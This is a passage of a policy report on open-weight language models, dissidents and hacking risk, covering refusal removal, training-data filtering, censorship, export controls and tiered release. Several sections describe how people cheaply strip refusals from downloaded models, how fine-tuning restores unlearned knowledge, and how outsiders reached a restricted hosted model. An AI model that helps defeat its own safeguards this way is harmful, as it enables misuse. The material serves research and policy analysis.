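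Wallace and colleagues had warned of this, and advised companies to consider absolute risk (how dangerous a model is in itself) as well as marginal risk. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level.

Moonshot has adopted a version of the marginal test. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It had also left hacking material out of the model's training. But if the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could still publish the strongest hacking model that anyone can download, as long as some closed model was stronger. Ament and colleagues noted that early figures suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they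 tested in their Firefox experiment.

Closed models are also improving quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke through it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models stay four to seven months behind, someone could publish one that does the same by about the middle of 2027, even though it would still be well behind the best closed models. UK AISI cautions that the gap may change.

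An absolute limit would avoid this problem, but companies would need a test that shows when a model has reached it. For hacking, a developer could at least refuse to publish any model that reliably breaks into a well-defended simulated network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found no single biology test equivalent to the hacking test The Last Ones, because a simulated network can include the whole attack, while a biology test covers only parts of the work.

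## Can dangerous abilities be kept out of a model that anyone can change?

Dissidents lose nothing if a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. If developers could leave out such abilities and keep the rest, they could publish strong models with much less worry. This would work only if dissidents do not need the dangerous abilities and people who download the model cannot easily restore them.

### What dissidents need

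AI could help democracy movements with tasks that require no knowledge of viruses or explosives. The Ash Center's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025) describes a large gap in tools for difficult or costly tasks such as background research, strategic coaching and power mapping (working out who can influence a decision). Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a Turkish pro-democracy group of twenty people whose AI drafts reports to donors from staff meetings and weekly updates.

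| What dissidents want help with | Closest dangerous use | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, law and history | None in particular | Very small |
| First aid and medicine | Making a pathogen or poison | Small |
| Planning a march | Planning an attack | Small |
| Leaflets, posts and invented identities | Propaganda and fraud | Large |
| Research on officials and companies | Profiling dissidents | Large |
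| Safe apps and devices | Breaking into computers | Large |

A model that can write a leaflet can also write a fake news story, and one that can find links between companies can also find links between activists. Developers cannot remove only the harmful uses of these abilities. But small, old models already do this, as CopyCop's fake news sites show, so publishing a better one probably adds less harm here than in hacking.

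Computer security is the hardest case because activists need help with it and better models make attackers much more dangerous. Someone who has built an app for reporting police violence needs to know whether strangers can read the reports. A model that checks this has to look for the same flaws as an attacker would.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of 430 test tasks, divides this work into three steps. Given a flaw in the programming language PHP, for example, a model first explains what is wrong with the code. It then writes a proof of concept, which crashes PHP and so confirms that the flaw is real. Finally, it tries to turn the flaw into an exploit, which could give an attacker access to the computer. Activists need the explanation and often the proof of concept, but seldom the exploit. But each step completes much of the work needed for the next. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must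 Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders also need AI with offensive skills.

Work on training models to refuse hazardous questions also suggests that hazardous knowledge is harder to separate from harmless knowledge in computer security than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) used general text to keep a model useful while teaching it to avoid hazardous biology. Doing the same for hacking required adding more than 4,000 documents about computer security, because the model otherwise tended to refuse harmless questions too.

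### Why refusals do not survive publication

A model learns most of its facts before developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves the knowledge in place, so anyone who undoes that training can get the answers.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 repositories (pages from which people can download a model) on Hugging Face with labels suggesting that someone had weakened the model's safeguards. The study gave 20 of the modified models unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation or help with a crime, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion, and more than half of the repositories used a file format designed for home computers.

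The count is rough because the search terms included "roleplay", which also describes many harmless models. A model can also comply with a request without giving an answer a criminal could use. Still, 80% is about four times 19.2%, so the modifications clearly worked.

Removing refusals takes little money or skill. The same study cites a team that removed most of them from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 with 2024 technology. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the process has recently become far more accessible and popular. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people released hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals after OpenAI published it. Most people who want such a model therefore only need to download one.

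People can also weaken refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that further training on ordinary, harmless data can erode them, so an activist group that adapts a model to its own documents could make it less safe without noticing. Researchers have also tried to erase dangerous knowledge from finished models, a process called unlearning. The framework reports that this has tended to hide the knowledge, and that a little further training can bring it back.

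The same weakness lets dissidents remove political censorship. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, collected 90 questions that a Qwen model often answered falsely, on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Several simple techniques produced more true answers, but none eliminated the false ones. Refusals that nobody could remove would hinder criminals, but Beijing could also use them for censorship.

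Before release, the developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss family of open models, tested the models with their refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The models gave no useful military or other dual-use information in the cases tested. A model cannot reveal information it never learned, even if someone removes its refusals.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether developers can keep a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the hazardous material.

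The researchers filtered the text in two stages. They first drew up a list of terms from 24,453 scientific papers on subjects related to biological weapons, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. This caught about 8% of the documents. A small model trained on examples labelled by experts could then check the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this check and removed every flagged document. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

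The researchers tested what the models had learned with an existing multiple-choice test on biology that borders on weapons work. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology.

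O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added after the original training.

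The researchers do not think 10,000 steps is a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and an attacker who can do that can probably do more. They expect the shortage of good material to be a bigger obstacle. The biology test and related datasets cost over $200,000 to make, even though the data was fairly harmless. Dangerous material could be harder to collect, which might stop a lone amateur but not a government.

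A greater weakness is that people can give the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An AI agent with web search could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the papers without AI, so the model's help would be limited. This argument is less convincing for novices, who may find a paper but need help understanding it, and explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best.

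Adding another safeguard after training made the models fail to answer questions even when the prompt included text containing the answer. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and included that text in the prompt.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any special knowledge.

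### What researchers found in 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to be dangerous, so they tested the method by trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of a model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The model trained without the medical words and phrases scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, and about the same on other subjects.

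Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but restoring the knowledge also took a smaller share of the original training as models grew.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a step to filtering. While training a model on the filtered text, they regularly pushed it away from some of the removed medical documents. They measured how much medical text a model then needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. With about a billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and one trained with the extra step needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In their smallest model, the extra step only tripled the amount.

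Even 2.09 million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or roughly a ten-thousandth of the original training text. The 100,000 tokens for filtering alone is the length of one book, far below the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted. One likely reason for the gap is that the tests differ. A model can quickly learn to predict the typical wording of medical papers, but it takes longer to learn enough facts to answer expert questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, models with the extra step still did worse on medical questions after they had caught up at predicting papers. Filtering therefore makes an ability slower to recover, but nobody yet knows by how much for a dangerous ability.

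Training several versions of a model on different data would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) replaced five training runs with one by adding small blocks to a model and making each specialise in a single subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or a rare programming language. A developer can delete any block before publishing the model. The remaining model was nearly as good as a normal one on general text, and it resisted limited retraining about as well as a model trained on filtered data.

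These experiments used small models. Roland and colleagues' largest had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Larger models are better at learning from text in a prompt, which could make the missing knowledge matter less.

Roland and colleagues tested whether their model could predict cybersecurity papers, which is very different from breaking into a computer. Much of hacking is ordinary programming, patience and reasoning, which a developer cannot filter out without ruining the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be strong at building attacks even though Moonshot left hacking material out of its training data.

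### Could a censor filter out history?

A keyword filter that removes papers on pathogens from training data could just as easily remove text that mentions dissidents. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that safety researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. Chinese companies already filter their training data, as the national standard requires. The Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, has built a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text for training models.

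So far, filtering has not made Chinese models ignorant of politics. Casademunt and colleagues found plenty of banned knowledge, as did earlier tests of DeepSeek's R1. The companies may filter lightly because the standard tolerates a little forbidden material and refusals are cheaper. With better filtering, a determined developer could probably remove much of what a model learns about Tiananmen, because dates, names and events are precise facts like those in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. Removing the ability to criticise a government or plan a march would be harder, because it draws on text about many ordinary subjects.

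Filtering censored history out of training data would be worse for users than refusals. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but completely false medical answers, and a model trained without the history could make up false accounts of it in the same way. Researchers now detect censorship partly by finding that a model can give true answers it usually withholds. If R1 had been filtered this way, there would have been no such answers to find, and Perplexity could not have uncensored it simply by training it to answer.

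Dissidents would have one advantage over people who want to make weapons, because books and articles about Tiananmen are easy to get outside China. Someone could put the history back into the model with little effort or paste an article into the prompt. But a user inside China would have to know what was missing, and few would. Ball and Hackemann call for outside audits and several competing models, not an end to safety research. These measures would help people notice when one model lacks information that others have. Developers could also publish what they filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading companies that mention filtering give no precise details of what they remove.

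### Which dangers a developer could remove

Detailed knowledge of how to make or alter pathogens is the best candidate for leaving out of training data, because it is among the most dangerous things a model could teach and dissidents have almost no use for it. Some developers of biological models already leave such material out. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Filtering would probably also suit knowledge of nuclear and chemical weapons, though researchers have tested it less there. Developers would need to check that the filter keeps information on first aid and common illnesses, which matters to people in an internet shutdown.

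Developers cannot filter out the abilities used for propaganda or profiling, because dissidents want the same abilities. Filtering also works poorly against hacking, but there activists and attackers need different levels of skill. Many activists want to avoid simple mistakes, such as an app that lets any user read everyone's messages, and a modest model can help them find those. The most dangerous attackers benefit from a model that can break into well-defended systems alone. A developer could therefore publish a model that is good at ordinary programming and hold back one that can do this. The few people who defend activists against government spyware would be left out, because they need the stronger model too.

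## What do governments allow, restrict or propose?

No federal law in the United States stops a developer from publishing a model that can break into well-defended systems. China and the European Union have more rules for published models, but leave most of those models unrestricted. All three find it easier to regulate the companies that make, host or buy a model than the people who already have a copy.

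### American export rules

The US Commerce Department requires a licence to send certain software and technical information abroad. Its rules do not apply to unclassified software and technology that someone has published, meaning made available to the public without limits on passing it on. Developers can publish a model's weights without an export licence, a freedom similar to the one programmers fought for years to win for encryption code.

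In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first export controls on model weights. They covered only the unpublished weights of models trained with an extremely large amount of computing. The Trump administration dropped the controls in May 2025.

Closed models turned out to be easier to shut down than open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable was available again by July, when Hugging Face's investigators tried it.

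It is unclear whether the department had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats as unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. Still, activists abroad who depended on Fable lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington, while those with a downloaded model kept theirs.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. The most obvious is before publication, when the developer has the only copy. Governments can also restrict the chips needed to train the next model. Neither measure affects copies of Qwen that people have already downloaded. Requiring a licence for published weights would not work well either because, as Just Security points out, developers would have to check who was downloading their models,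 which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees also examined whether those companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

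The House committees found that Chinese models were already common. Airbnb runs modified versions of Qwen on American servers, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that one would take up to six months. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, according to the committees, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year.

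The committees accept that running a Chinese model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Their main worries are that the United States will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, as it did with Huawei's network equipment, and that the models help hackers. They say someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for about $4,400.

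The House Homeland Security Committee also cites public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is one of the few known cases of serious crime involving a Chinese model. But an attacker could also use DeepSeek's online service, so the case alone does not show that publishing the weights enabled the attack.

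The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains. None of the recommendations that Bot Mutiny and IANS describe would stop a private person from downloading Qwen.

The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the chairmen also asked the administration to let American developers of open-weight models use federal computing resources. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These measures could help dissidents if they produced better American models that run on a laptop, because people asking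 about Chinese politics would have less need for a model trained to avoid the subject.

### Could Washington ban a downloadable model?

Congress has so far restricted only what the government buys and uses. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, notes that the annual defence bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks a ban on downloads may be unlawful.

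After Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, the administration considered going further. Officials discussed adding the company to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. By November they were considering a milder plan to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to a Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Reuters could not tell whether the plan was gaining support.

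Senate negotiators are working on a bill that would let the government block the release of AI models it judges unsafe. People close to the talks told Reuters that the bill would cover only the most advanced models, and that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks but could challenge a blocking decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text.

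Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a House Republican draft bill, by Representative Bill Huizenga, that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that copy American models and consider sanctions against them. Although the bill targets copying rather than the publishing of weights, sanctions could make American site operators wary of hosting those companies' models.

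| Measure | Status | Effect on someone who wants a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek from Pentagon systems | Law | None outside the Pentagon |
| Putting a developer on the Entity List | Z.ai is on it; officials considered adding Moonshot | No direct effect, because the list restricts what Americans supply to the developer |
| Disclosing use of Chinese AI | Under discussion in November | None for individuals |
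| Making American hosts liable | Under discussion in the summer | Sites such as Hugging Face might delete the model |
| Blocking unsafe releases | Senate draft | Little, unless the law also covers sites that host foreign models |

The Senate bill's effect on open-weight models will depend on how it defines the "most advanced" models. If it compares each model with the best available, most open-weight models will be exempt, but a fixed level of ability would eventually cover them. Either way, Z.ai does not need the US government's permission to publish. If the government blocked an American open-weight model and Z.ai released an equally capable one a month later, the block would delay criminals by a month and leave dissidents with only the Chinese model.

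Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Large companies would probably obey, because they have lawyers and a lot to lose. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could make it delete models. But people would still have their own copies and could get more from Chinese sites, and the police would struggle to identify a renamed model. Anysphere, the maker of the coding program Cursor, built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, and this became public only when an outside developer recognised the original. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC, in a report quoted by Slashdot, that banning Chinese open models is ultimately impossible.

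Even a partial ban could hurt dissidents. If Hugging Face had to delete everything built on a Chinese model, the uncensored versions of Qwen would become much harder to get than the official version.

A ban or licensing system would also face a constitutional challenge. An appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but nobody reads billions of weights the way programmers read source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. When American states licensed films, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. The Senate draft's right to go to court would provide part of this protection.

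### Who opposes restrictions, and who is accused of wanting them

The technology industry has lobbied against a ban. Microsoft organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 235 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid premature restrictions.

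Many of the signatories would lose money from a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and DoorDash uses Chinese ones. The signatories make arguments about American business and security and do not mention censorship. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers in December, stressing lower costs, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

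Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The two companies earn money mainly from closed models, and critics accuse them of wanting rules that would hold back their competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who say the warnings could lead to regulatory capture, where rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

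An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that "advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for testing new models quickly. OpenAI publishes the open-weight gpt-oss models and later signed Microsoft's letter. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in better models. The International Center for Law & Economics reports his claim in an article that disputes it.

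Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the accusations by saying, "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead supports keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on large-scale copying of American models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He considers models that lack dangerous abilities a public good.

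Critics still have reason to look closely at mandatory tests, because they could affect open and closed models differently. If two models can give equally useful instructions for making a pathogen, the government might approve the closed one, because its developer can monitor users, and block the open-weight one. This would reflect a difference in danger, but it would also help companies that sell closed models. The effect on dissidents would depend on whether the limit also applied to models that are merely good at programming.

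An article in Tech Policy Press takes a position between the two camps. It opposes banning open models, foreign or domestic, but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks, as other developers should.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

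The exemption protects people who use models already available, such as Qwen3.8 27B. It may not cover new models, because a model is not yet public when its developer first releases it. The simplified licence would then give officials a chance to stop a release, which they can now do only by less formal means. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

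Beijing has so far tolerated open releases, apparently because it trusts its other controls on people who organise. If it started refusing licences for the strongest models, both activists outside China and hackers would lose access to future versions of some of the best models they can run. Officials could also use the licensing system to demand stricter political training before approving a release, though nothing in the draft suggests this.

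### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, including most language models, since August 2025. It requires developers to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation but must still meet the other two requirements. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely.

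The European Commission interprets "freely" strictly. Under its 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it forbids commercial use or makes large users get separate permission. Meta's Llama licence requires such permission, and Sharma says Kimi K3's makes large hosting businesses negotiate with Moonshot. Llama and Kimi K3 therefore probably do not qualify, even though anyone can download them.

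The exemption also ends for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common way to estimate the amount is to multiply the parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the threshold. V3 would not be presumed to pose a systemic risk on this basis, though the Commission can designate a model for other reasons. The amount of training computation is also a poor guide to whether a model will help with hacking, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing.

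Developers above the threshold must test their models for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if they publish the weights. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that existing rules do not adequately address the risks of models that nobody can recall.

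The law places few burdens on people who adapt models for activists. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Removing the political censorship from Qwen takes far less than that. An exile group in Berlin could therefore publish an uncensored version without having to document the whole model.

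Some companies prefer to avoid the EU's rules. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not permit people and companies based in the EU to use the model. They can still get the files, because country restrictions achieve little once weights are public.

### Sanctions and country blocks

If the woman planning a protest lives in Iran, she has a different legal problem, because American sanctions forbid companies and individuals in the United States to provide most goods and services to Iranians. The US Treasury makes exceptions through general licences, which companies can rely on without applying. In September 2022, after Iran cut internet access during nationwide protests, the Treasury issued General License D-2 to let technology companies offer Iranians more ways to communicate.

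The licence covers services and software for exchanging communications over the internet, including chat, email, social media, video conferencing, online learning and automated translation, as well as cloud services that support them. It does not mention AI models. A company could argue that the licence already covers a chatbot that translates or teaches, but that argument is harder to make for one that plans a protest route or writes code. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to ask the Treasury first.

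Published weights have a stronger legal position under American sanctions than chatbots do. The law behind most of these sanctions doesn't let the president restrict information and informational materials, such as books and films. The Treasury applies this exemption mainly to works that already exist, not to services or material made to order. A finished model that anyone can download fits the exemption better than a chatbot that writes a new answer to every question. It is uncertain whether a court would treat weights like a book, for the same reason that it is uncertain whether weights count as speech.

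The US Treasury has similar exceptions for internet communication in Cuba and Russia, and the United States ended most of its sanctions on Syria in 2025. China is not under a general embargo, so sanctions would not stop American companies from offering many ordinary AI services there.

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless leave China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off their lists of supported countries. OpenAI began blocking software in China from connecting to its models in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China. People in these countries still use the services through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts used from unsupported places. An Iranian activist could therefore lose access to the service and their saved chats even if the Iranian government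 took no action.

The blocks also affect which models people use. Iranians cannot officially use ChatGPT or Claude, but American sanctions do not stop Alibaba from offering them Qwen. American companies' open-weight models, such as gpt-oss and Nemotron, are the main exception, but Iranians may have to get them through a site whose operators are also wary of American sanctions.

GitHub restricted accounts in Iran in 2019 because of the sanctions, then applied for a specific licence. In January 2021 it announced that the Treasury had allowed it to offer its full service to developers there. Hugging Face, OpenAI or Anthropic could apply for a similar licence. The Treasury could also add AI models and services to the general licence, which would help Iranians use American models without anyone having to publish new weights.

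## Can staged or tiered release reach dissidents without reaching everyone?

A developer can widen access to a model step by step (staged release), or give different groups different models or degrees of access (tiered access), instead of publishing it to everyone at once or keeping it closed. A journalist in Tehran might get a capable model while a ransomware gang waits for it or never gets it. Developers have tried both approaches since 2019, and some of the files they gave to selected users soon became available to everyone else.

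### GPT-2, Llama and a leak at Mistral

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story in fairly convincing prose. It published only a small version at first because it feared misuse, such as mass-produced fake news. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes this decision as the start of the company's retreat from fully open releases. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

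Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, two recent graduates of Brown University built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI's nine-month delay prevented any harm, because GPT-2 was too weak to do much. But the episode shows that a delay protects people only until someone else publishes an equivalent.

Meta tried tiered access in February 2023 with Llama, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply, Meta judged each application, and the licence barred commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the model files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

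Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which could run Llama on an ordinary laptop. Ollama, which the Human Rights Foundation teaches activists to use, was originally built on top of llama.cpp. Some of the software that lets dissidents run models privately therefore developed around a model whose restricted release had failed. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

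A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a company trace a file. A watermark may discourage further leaks, but it cannot bring back copies already downloaded.

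### Who got the strongest hacking models in 2026

In 2026, American companies restricted their strongest hacking models by keeping the weights and letting only selected customers use the models over a network.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April with Claude Mythos Preview. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, from over 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

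OpenAI also accepts applications from individuals, but it does not approve everyone. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants may have to describe their organisation, explain what defensive work they want to do and prove that they are trustworthy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* compares how the model responded to ordinary and approved users who asked for code that exploits a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. For ordinary users, GPT-5.5 refused or offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site uses a vulnerable version. For an approved user, it built a deliberately vulnerable server and the code to attack it. Most activists who run a website need only the safer help, so they would lose little by staying in the ordinary tier.

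The US government sometimes decides who gets access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026, Associated Press) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default and that it expected to widen access within weeks. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies competing, without a clear idea of the rules, for "trusted partner" status, which brings early access to the most advanced models. An exile group that had criticised the administration could not be sure of fair treatment.

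Z.ai briefly restricted GLM-5.3 in August, when selected security partners tested it in controlled settings before the company published the weights. Gabriel Wagner of the safety organisation Concordia AI said this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models.

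The weights came out three days earlier than planned, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. By 2 September the site counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs about 377 GB of memory for its 753 billion parameters, and Flash needs about 161 GB for its 321 billion. Even Flash would not fit on a Mac with 128 GB. A gang that rents servers can run either model, but a dissident with a laptop would have to use someone else's computer.

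Outsiders can also get into a hosted model. According to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and were still using it when Bloomberg reported the access on 21 April. They reportedly did not use it for hacking. Anthropic was investigating whether they had got in through a contractor's systems. A company can close a route like that, but Meta could not disable the leaked Llama files.

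In August Anthropic began giving more customers the results of Claude Mythos 5's work without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the model in the background and return only a security alert or a suggested repair. Users cannot ask these tools to write an attack.

None of Anthropic's eleven named launch partners is a human rights group. Dissidents may still benefit, because they use the same software as everyone else. Tor Browser, for example, is a modified version of Firefox, so when Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, Tor users can become safer too. Anthropic is also offering $35 million in credits to people who secure open-source software, and many circumvention tools are open source.

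### Proposals for sorting models and users

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could stay open. Developers would offer the riskier but scientifically useful ones only to credentialed researchers, under rules like those of UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other people could experiment with a model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

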